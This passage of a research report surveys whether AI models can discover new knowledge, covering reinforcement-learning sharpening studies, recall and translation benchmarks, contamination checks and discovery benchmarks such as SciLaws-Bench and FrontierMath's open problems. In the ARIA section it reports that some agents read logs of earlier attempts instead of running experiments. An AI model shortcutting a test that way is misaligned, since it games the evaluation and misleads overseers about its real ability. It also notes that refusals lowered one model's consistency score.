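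Their explanation starts from the number of texts a model could write, which is vastly larger than the number of moves in Go. AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing and learn to play well on its own. A language model that started from nothing would almost never earn a reward, so it has to rely on the habits it learned in pretraining, and anything far from those habits is usually nonsense. Distillation, training a model on the worked answers of a stronger one, did widen the range in their tests. This report counts that as acquisition, because the new methods came from the stronger model.

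### Lucky answers and other replies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. A mathematics answer is often just a number, so a model that tries hundreds of times can reach it through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning than before at every k up to 1,024.

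Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more frequent. The main one is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But the proof applies only if the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it does not show that a model can acquire a method it never uses.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve. For 24 of the original model's 25 problems, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

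*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests another explanation: models often study worked solutions to the same questions before reinforcement learning, leaving little to discover. When the researchers skipped that stage, reinforcement learning improved results with both one and 32 attempts per question. The explanation cannot fully account for the earlier findings, because Yue and colleagues also skipped the stage in their main mathematics experiments. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to tell whether the original model would catch up, since the original models in the earlier study often did so only after tens or hundreds.

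The same caution applies to *KARL* (2026), which reports on an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16. This is a large gain, and Yue and colleagues had suggested that many-step tasks might allow more discovery. But the test stopped at 16 attempts, so it doesn't show whether the original model would have caught up at 256.

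### The findings of 2026

The newest results mostly support sharpening as the usual effect of training, but they also show conditions under which training can go further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the familiar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised the model's success rate by 2.1 points when it had one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% when it had 64 attempts.

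Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they were trained from. All of the originals already wrote out long reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing more answers before the length limit, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the original had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the problems that the original solved but the trained model finished and got wrong in all eight tries, the third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. Much of the gain under tight limits came from finishing. On problems where the trained models had gained under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the originals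 0.44. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the originals reached 0.80. Eight failed tries is a low bar for counting a problem as beyond the original, so the small third part is strong evidence against new ability in these models, which have at most 32 billion parameters.

This is partly because of how GRPO, a common training method, assigns credit. The model attempts a problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by first finding problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 such problems and then continued with reinforcement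 learning. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, although here a teacher supplied the first solutions beyond that range.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model has to succeed by itself before reinforcement learning takes hold. The researchers trained very small models from scratch in a world of simple puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer in time. A single number predicted whether reinforcement learning would teach the switch: the expected number of groups of attempts in which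 at least one attempt switched and won. The model had an even chance of learning the switch at about 35 such groups, and a nine in ten chance at about 80.

When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and it became even rarer. At one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as much training, so in this case the apparent inability to discover it came from too little training. If the same threshold applied to an action that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, reaching 35 successful groups of 16 would take about 350,000 attempts.

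A run that learned the switch usually learned it for all nine rules in the test at once. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. So a general skill can carry over to cases where the model never used it successfully in training, as long as it has worked often enough elsewhere. It is unknown whether the threshold of 35 holds for large language models, and even in the puzzle world it changed with model size and training settings.

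Some researchers now treat sharpening as a problem to fix. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for succeeding within k attempts instead of on the first. The value of k controls how far the model narrows.

### Which arguments apply to a whole system

Sutton's argument about evaluation applies to a predictor on its own, not to a system that includes a checker, and AI proofs of open problems have since refuted any claim that such systems can never discover anything. The results of Nagarajan and colleagues also concern a predictor trained on examples, with no filtering of its output. A system that discarded the incoherent, copied and repeated outputs could still use the rest, though it would need more attempts.

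Yue and colleagues studied models without a checker attached, but pass@k equals the success rate of a system that makes k attempts and has a perfect checker. Their finding that the original model has the higher pass@k at large k is therefore encouraging for search. An answer within the original model's range may also be new to people, since a model can give a small probability to a proof that nobody has written. Researchers can't test whether it does by using contest problems with known answers.

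The limit that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured applies to whole systems, because search and reinforcement learning cannot use an answer that the model almost never generates, unless a related skill transfers or someone supplies a hint. Zahavy's argument also applies to whole systems when the hard part is choosing the axioms and no checker can quickly determine whether the choice was good.

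## What recall and translation benchmarks measure

Most published scores for language models come from tests with answer keys that people write before any model sees the questions. As in the 2014 test, a model could get full marks without producing anything new. Some test makers require that the answers already be known. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, includes a recall test in which Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer, because the aim is to measure what a model retained from training.

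### Scoring a test of factual recall

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the questions and answers were written and checked. One person wrote a question with a single, unchanging answer and linked to a web page that supported it. A second person answered it independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. At least one of four replies from OpenAI models also had to be wrong, so many of the questions are obscure.

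A grading model compares each reply with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If C is the share of all questions answered correctly and A is the share correct among those attempted, the overall score is

F = 2CA / (C + A)

GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined only 1%, for a score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right but declined 35%, so it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted and scored 35.0. The score therefore depends on how often a model guesses as well as how much it can recall.

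In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA test to 1,000 questions and corrected errors in its answer key. In runs by the research group Epoch AI, published on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of these questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch AI now tells models that wrong guesses are not penalized, and reports the share of all questions answered correctly.

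A perfect score on the original test would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the model had memorised the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have faulty or ambiguous answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years. A model could lose marks on such questions by giving a true answer that differs from the key. It would also lose marks if it discovered that an accepted date was wrong and gave the correct one.

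### Scoring a translation

A sentence can have many good translations, so a translation test usually compares the machine's output with a reference, a translation by a person. BLEU, a long-established metric, counts matching words and short sequences of words:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, B is exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r and 1 otherwise.

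If the reference is "The cat is sleeping on the sofa" and the machine writes "The cat is sleeping on the couch", six of its seven words match, as do five of the six pairs, four of the five triples and three of the four sequences of four words, so the BLEU score is about 0.81. "The cat is sleeping on the roof" gets the same score, although it gives the wrong location. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but a translation that improves on the reference still loses points where its wording differs.

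ChrF, another metric, matches sequences of characters. Newer metrics such as Comet are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and some versions need no reference translation. Any automatic metric can also favour systems optimised for it. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that produce several drafts and choose among them with an automatic quality estimate. Human judgement is the usual standard, although *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human raters often agree poorly with one another.

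Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, tried a different method. They collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most leading systems get wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all gave the nurses a feminine noun in Czech, although the sentence makes clear that they are men. The contributor of each example supplies a correct translation and rules describing the mistake to look for, and a language model checks each output against the rules. The methods give very different results on the part of the collection that the researchers use for evaluation:

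| Translator | Passed all the rules | ChrF | Comet without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 100 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 46.6 | 69.8 |

The human translation scores 100 on ChrF because it is the reference, and it passes the rules because the collection includes only examples where it did. The three translators rank in the opposite order in the last column. Independent annotators who had not seen the rules ranked them in the same order as the first two columns, giving the human translations 81.4 out of 100, Gemini's 77.0 and Google Translate's 39.4.

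### Contamination, similar text and averages

Contamination is a risk for any test whose questions are public. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, are widely available online. That doesn't show that a model memorised them, and a more direct check is whether the model can reconstruct a question. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models this way on three sets of medical questions. When given answer choices, the models scored on average 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not. The difference was 14.5 points when the choices were removed.

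Some of that gap may arise because the questions a model can reconstruct are also easier or concern more common diseases. The study also compared larger and smaller models from the same company. The questions that only the larger model got right tended to be ones it was less able to reconstruct. This evidence is weaker, partly because one comparison used only 90 questions, but it suggests that memorising questions is not the main reason larger models score higher.

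Text that only resembles a test question can also help a model answer it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two ways to detect reliance on memory. A model that relies on memory may fail when the tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, or may keep giving the old answer when the tester changes a detail that alters it. *MemoReason* (2026) instead pairs factual documents with invented ones that have the same structure and questions, so that what a model already knows can help it only with the factual documents. Models did worse on the invented ones.

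A test can also contain near-duplicate questions. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Removing questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another shrank the test from 4,326 to 2,664 questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed, from 55.1 to 54.4. The researchers preferred to keep harder questions, which may have hidden some of the effect. Still, the duplicates seem to have narrowed the test's coverage more than they inflated the score.

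An average score also reveals little about an ability that few of the questions test. Only 3.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified require reasoning, such as working out the time between two dates, so a model that failed all of them could still score 96.3%. The 2014 test had the opposite weighting, with most of the marks on innovation items. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. At most 3.7 points of that 17.6-point gain can have come from the reasoning questions, so most of it must be in recall.

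### Familiar questions with the rules changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested whether models had learned general methods by changing the usual rules of a task. In base 9, for example, 27 + 34 is 62 instead of 61, because a digit carries over at nine. Carrying works the same way in any base, so a model that had learned it as a general method should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. The results for GPT-4 on two-digit sums were:

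| Base | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to ordinary arithmetic. This suggests that the amount of similar text in its training mattered. The model had mostly understood the instructions, since it could give the number after a given one in base 9 in 90% of cases. The pattern was similar in programming. When Wu and colleagues invented a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5% on problems where the change mattered.

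However, GPT-4 did more than recite. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum, and that a model can use both on the same task.

These results describe models from early 2023. Current models make the same kind of mistake, but much less often on the most similar recent test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examined 18 models' wrong answers to simple questions. In about 8% of these wrong answers, the model had either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, such as an altered key condition in a riddle. These errors occurred in roughly 440 of almost 59,000 attempts. The rate would be higher on a test made up entirely of altered riddles, but the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was very reliable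 at the exam's mathematical and symbolic tasks, some of which require following rules that don't depend on what the symbols mean.

### Humanity's First Exam

The exam measures whether a model gets easy questions right every time. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam includes an original question only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one model in a mid-2026 panel got it wrong. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

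If a model answers a question correctly c times out of n, the chance that k attempts drawn from those n are all correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is much stricter than pass@k, which needs only one success. A model that is right five times out of six has a pass@4 of 100%, since any four attempts include a right answer, but a pass^4 of only one third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family to get the chance of 16 right answers in a row:

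| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points over 16 attempts. Anthropic's safety filters account for some of the larger gap, since refusals lowered Opus's score over 16 attempts by 4.4 points. On average, about half the points that models lost came from questions they got wrong all six times, and the other half came from questions they sometimes got right.

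Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped little with these errors. With less reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score over 16 attempts fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

A model that failed one question in a family usually got the other three right every time, which would be unexpected if it lacked the underlying skill. Models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

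The questions are easy for people, but people still make slips. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the final set of original questions right, below the best models' scores on a single attempt, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. Each volunteer answered a question only once, so their consistency is unknown. If every attempt had an independent 90.8% chance of success, a person would get 16 right in a row only about 21% of the time.

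Consistency matters less for discovery when a checker can reject the failures. But in a long argument that nobody checks along the way, even rare errors add up. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step has only about a 36% chance of completing 50 independent steps without a mistake.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead collected very difficult questions from experts in many disciplines. In early 2025, the best model answered 8% of them correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported a score of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude could use tools, which may explain part of the rise, but a gain this large in under two years still shows that models have become much better at answering expert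 questions.

However hard these questions are, the experts had to supply unambiguous answers that others could verify, so a model that scored 100% would not add to human knowledge. A person or model answering an exam question also has the hint that somebody has already found a definite answer. Researchers working on an open problem often don't know whether a conjecture is true, whether existing methods can prove it, or whether it is the right question.

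The exam can still reveal an ability that matters for research. If a model works out an answer that isn't in its training data, without looking it up, the answer is at least new to the model. But the total score doesn't separate these answers from those the model remembered or found with a search tool.

### Whether known-answer scores predict discovery

Wu and colleagues argue against dismissing ordinary benchmarks. On most of their tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones. One of the exceptions was a task about locating objects. When they rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, while that of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%.

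These comparisons are only indirect evidence about discovery, because the altered questions also had known answers. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues tried their models on open problems. A direct test would give many models the same open problems, number of attempts and checker, count the failures as well as the successes, and compare the ranking with the models' benchmark scores. Benchmark scores and the number of open problems solved by AI both rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, but that does not establish a link between them. Developers also gave their systems more computing power and better tools in that period, and they tend to try open problems with their strongest models. Even a real correlation would be hard to see among the best models on an easy test, since the top five on Humanity's First Exam are within about two points of one another on a single attempt.

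Mastery of existing knowledge is still likely to have some connection to discovery, because discoveries build on what is already known. Swanson could not have linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease without understanding articles on both. A model that doesn't know a theorem is far less likely to propose a proof that needs it. Knowing existing results also helps a model avoid presenting an old one as new.

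The translation results of Zouhar and colleagues show that mastery may not be enough. On average, models passed 7.3% of the difficult examples when they translated normally, 13.0% when they first wrote their own rules about what to watch for, and 89.8% when they were given the human contributors' rules. Some of the contributors' rules gave away the answer, such as that "babka" meant a pastry. But many of the failures seem to have happened because the models didn't notice where the difficulty lay, and someone working on an open problem has no such rules to consult.

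## How benchmarks of discovery are built and scored

A benchmark of discovery needs questions whose answers a model cannot have read, and a way to mark the replies. Some researchers take their questions from papers published after a model was trained, or train models only on old text. Others invent laws of nature and hide them in data. Mathematicians have set unsolved problems and problems with unpublished solutions. Other benchmarks test whether models can judge if other people's ideas are new, which is a different skill from discovery.

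### Questions from new biology papers

DBench-Bio is a time-split test in biology, designed so that a program can rebuild it every month. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, describe how it works:

1. The program collects abstracts from highly ranked journals in 12 fields, such as cell biology, neuroscience and pharmacology. It goes by the date on which each article entered PubMed, an index of medical research.
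2. A language model turns the main finding of each abstract into one question and a reference answer.
3. A language model rates each pair from 1 to 5 for relevance to the field, for clarity, and for whether it concerns the paper's main finding. A pair needs at least 4 for relevance and 5 for the other two.
4. The model under test answers the question. A judge model compares the answer with the reference and gives it 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (correct and complete).

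The first edition had 4,231 questions based on papers from December 2025, and the second had 3,791 based on papers from January 2026. Three biologists also rated a sample, and their ratings were close enough to the judge model's that Yang and colleagues used the model instead of the biologists.

One question is how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. According to the source paper, brusatol binds to an enzyme called P4HA2 and causes the cell to break the enzyme down. The cell then produces less lactate, which changes the proteins that package its DNA and reduces the activity of a gene the cell needs to divide. One model listed five other mechanisms, including suppression of an antioxidant pathway. All five sounded plausible, but none was in the reference answer.

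OpenAI's GPT-5 family led in nearly every field, but Yang and colleagues judged the scores low overall. All models did worst in mathematical and computational biology. GPT-5-Mini barely improved when it could search PubMed for earlier papers, but it did better as an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching.

Yang and colleagues also compared these scores with results on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of existing knowledge. The reasoning models all scored above 90% on those questions. Gemini 3 Flash led on MMLU-Pro but did relatively poorly on DBench-Bio, while Baichuan-M2 came last on both. This suggests that basic knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for answering the newer questions. However, the order of the top models on MMLU-Pro means little because their scores were so close.

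The tested models and the papers are not strictly separated in time. Three of the models, including GPT-5.2, came out between 11 and 23 December 2025, after some of the December papers. Preprints are probably a bigger risk, because training data usually ends well before a model's release, but biologists often post a paper online months before a journal publishes it. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the tested models, also filtered the questions and graded the answers.

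Some questions cover established knowledge, so a model can earn marks on them from memory. One is about how cancer cells evade the immune system, and its reference answer includes the protein PD-L1, which blocks attacks by immune cells. Biologists knew this long before December 2025.

### Whether predicting a finding equals making it

The brusatol question includes part of the discovery, that the compound slows stomach cancer, which the researchers had to establish themselves. Other questions require details that nobody could work out without an experiment. For example, one question is about SYB-1, a protein from a species of pipefish, and the reference answer is that its effect on immunity involves arachidonic acid metabolism. A biologist without laboratory data would probably miss this too. Yang and colleagues do not report how well biologists do on the questions, so it is hard to tell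 how low the models' scores are.

A model that predicted the brusatol mechanism correctly would have a good hypothesis but no evidence for it. Swanson was in the same position with fish oil until somebody ran a trial. Such predictions could still help laboratories choose which experiments to run first. But on this test the answer is new only to the model, since a paper has already reported it.

The reference answer may also be wrong or incomplete. Brusatol could act on stomach cancer in several ways, and a model would lose marks for naming a real mechanism that the paper did not study. SimpleQA also has faulty reference answers, but the problem is worse here because nobody has had time to replicate the findings.

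### Models that have read only old text

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test, which is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing more generally whether AI systems can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. The test requires a specially trained model because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

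So far there are more proposals than results. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, one of the largest models of this kind. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of English from before 1931. They suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions and ideas, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but report no attempt. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (July 2026) cites a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at the 1911 test, but still treats a successful rediscovery as hypothetical.

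Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models some examples of Python code and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, although larger ones did better. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, a model called talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a one-character change, with 100 tries allowed, is weak evidence of that.

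Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult, and in a test of discovery, one modern footnote could reveal the answer. Talkie, for example, can give facts about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books, and modern text-recognition software sometimes inserts them into scanned pages. Later knowledge could also have got in when Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to help train talkie for conversation.

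One way to look for leaks is to measure how much a text surprises the model, using −log p, the same error used in pretraining. Talkie's surprise was higher for descriptions of historical events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds direct questions about 2,344 events, and a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Surprise can be hard to interpret, however. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a model of classical Chinese, surprise increased gradually, starting before 1840, partly because many of the court chronicles in the training data end in 1820. Other models of older text showed a similar rise whether or not their data stopped in 1840.

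Failure on Hassabis's test would be weak evidence about current AI, because models trained only on old text are much weaker than current ones. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Success would be more informative, but people would have to rule out hints. Whoever writes the prompt knows general relativity and could slip in a key idea, just as the adult does in Boden's *Macbeth* example. Even a collection with no text from after 1911 could contain Einstein's first step, since he had proposed in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

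### Equations that nobody has published

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the formula behind a set of measurements. It uses newly invented laws, which a model cannot have read about. Older tests used textbook equations, which a model can often recall from the names of the variables.

Of the benchmark's 239 problems, 111 are known physics equations rearranged into less familiar forms. The researchers chose one input in each equation and solved for it. The formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², could become a formula for speed this way, v = √(2E/m). They dropped any rearranged equation that a language model could guess without seeing data.

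The other 128 problems contain invented terms. For a chemical reaction, GPT-4o listed standard terms for the rate at which a substance A changes, such as −kA, and then proposed unfamiliar ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). A hidden law might combine the two:

dA/dt = −k₁A + k₂A²/(1 + βA⁴)

The researchers checked that a computer could solve each equation, asked GPT-4o whether it was new in its context, generated data from it, and had two experts check that it was plausible.

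The main score is the share of problems for which the model finds the right form of the equation, ignoring the values of the constants. GPT-4o judged this, and agreed with human evaluators in 94.6% of a sample of 130 problems. Shojaee and colleagues also measured how well each formula predicts data:

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the formula's prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect formula scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. On the invented laws, they also measured the error outside the range of the training data, where a wrong formula that happened to fit that data is more likely to fail.

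With up to 1,000 language model calls per problem, the best method found 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the invented laws, the best results ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. The models tested were small or old, and the strongest was GPT-4o-mini. When they had to guess from the description alone, they found at most 7.2% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the invented laws, so memory was of little use.

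A program may be able to score well on the invented laws without any understanding of science. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026), Yao, Yin and colleagues built a simple search program that never reads the problem descriptions. It builds a formula from a fixed list of at most 60 candidate terms, such as powers, sines and exponentials. In each of up to five rounds, it adds the term that most reduces the error and refits all the constants. Its formulas were accurate to within 1% on 77.7% of the problems, compared with 63.6% for the agent in *SR-Scientist* (2025), the best published result from a method using a language model.

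Adding a language model's suggestions to the list rarely solved more problems unless Yao and colleagues had first removed everything except polynomials from it. An ordinary search could assemble the new equations because their parts were familiar. Yao and colleagues argue that the benchmark's total score therefore cannot show whether a language model contributed any scientific knowledge, though they do not dispute that the benchmark guards against memorised formulas.

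### SciLaws-Bench

In a successor benchmark, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 118 problems from active research in six disciplines, each with real data and at least one published formula. They use each problem in two ways.

In the first, the model gets the real data and tries to beat the published formulas. For most measures of error, its score on data it has not seen is

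S = 1 − ½ × (error of its formula / error of the best published formula)

with a minimum of 0. Matching the best published formula scores 0.5, halving its error scores 0.75, and a perfect prediction scores 1. A judge model separately checks whether the formula obeys known scientific constraints.

In the second, the model explores a simulated world in which a published law has extra terms. The law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might have an added term for energy lost with distance. The model starts without data and chooses which measurements to make, within a budget. It scores 0.5 for finding the published form, 0.75 for also finding most of the added terms, and 1 for finding the complete law.

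These are the averages for four of the 14 models, as percentages:

| Model | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

The last column combines mastery and discovery in one score, so a model that remembered the published formula every time but found none of the added terms would score 50. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the worlds, and GPT-4o-mini recovered it in none. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published form but none found the complete law.

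To measure the role of memory, Huang and colleagues gave each model only the names of a problem's variables and asked it five times for the published formula. All 14 models could recall the formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46. When the models then explored the simulated worlds, they found the published form in 92% of attempts on the 11 problems all of them could recall, but in only 61% on the 46 that none could. They found the complete law in about 12% to 13% of attempts in both groups, so remembering the original law did not help them find what had changed.

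The real data give models a chance to improve on published science. On the 46 problems whose formulas no model could recall, GPT-6 clearly beat the best published formula 59% of the time. But a better fit does not necessarily mean a better law. On one problem in nuclear physics, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

The models also had trouble recognising their best ideas, as Sutton's argument predicts. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini produce several formulas for each real problem and choose among them, five at a time. In 60% of cases, it passed over a formula that was better on fit or validity and no worse on the other. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually submitted a formula close to the best they had tried, so stronger models seem to lose less through poor selection.

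A weakness of the hidden laws is that AI agents proposed the extra terms, which may therefore resemble the changes language models are most likely to generate. The tasks also specify which variables matter, whereas a scientist often has to find that out.

### Inventing whole worlds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, invented the science as well. In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), an AI system called Albert explores five virtual worlds, each with about five rules that do not hold on Earth. Albert can use three to six virtual instruments and has up to 24 hours to propose theories, test them and submit an answer.

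Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA reports the best of three runs and does not penalise wrong rules, so a system could raise its score by submitting many guesses. These results therefore show what the models can find in their best run, and are weaker evidence of how far to trust their theories.

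In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs. It also keeps the rules secret so that they don't enter training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules are fair.

### Open problems with an automatic checker

The tests described so far mostly have known answers. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, uses unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has its own automatic checker, which Epoch calls a verifier.

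One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to try, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem, of up to one million tokens each, and can run programs and search the web. If the verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician has to confirm it before Epoch adds it to the main score. An editorial board of mathematicians helped choose the problems. One member, Thomas Bloom, says they are all reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians, which he considers the best one can hope for because tastes differ so much.

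The verifier cannot detect whether a solution is new, so the evidence that a problem is open comes from people who know the subject. For instance, the conjecture behind the first AI solution came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, they failed to prove it then, and later attempts also failed.

Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026. The change log on its *FrontierMath* page shows how much the number solved by AI depends on who gets the credit. On 11 August, Epoch listed an algebra problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃ as solved by humans, because the solvers could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. A day later, it listed the Hadamard matrix problem as provisionally solved by AI, crediting Claude and three people. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would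 probably not have solved without AI, and applied it to several. Epoch recommends counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories.

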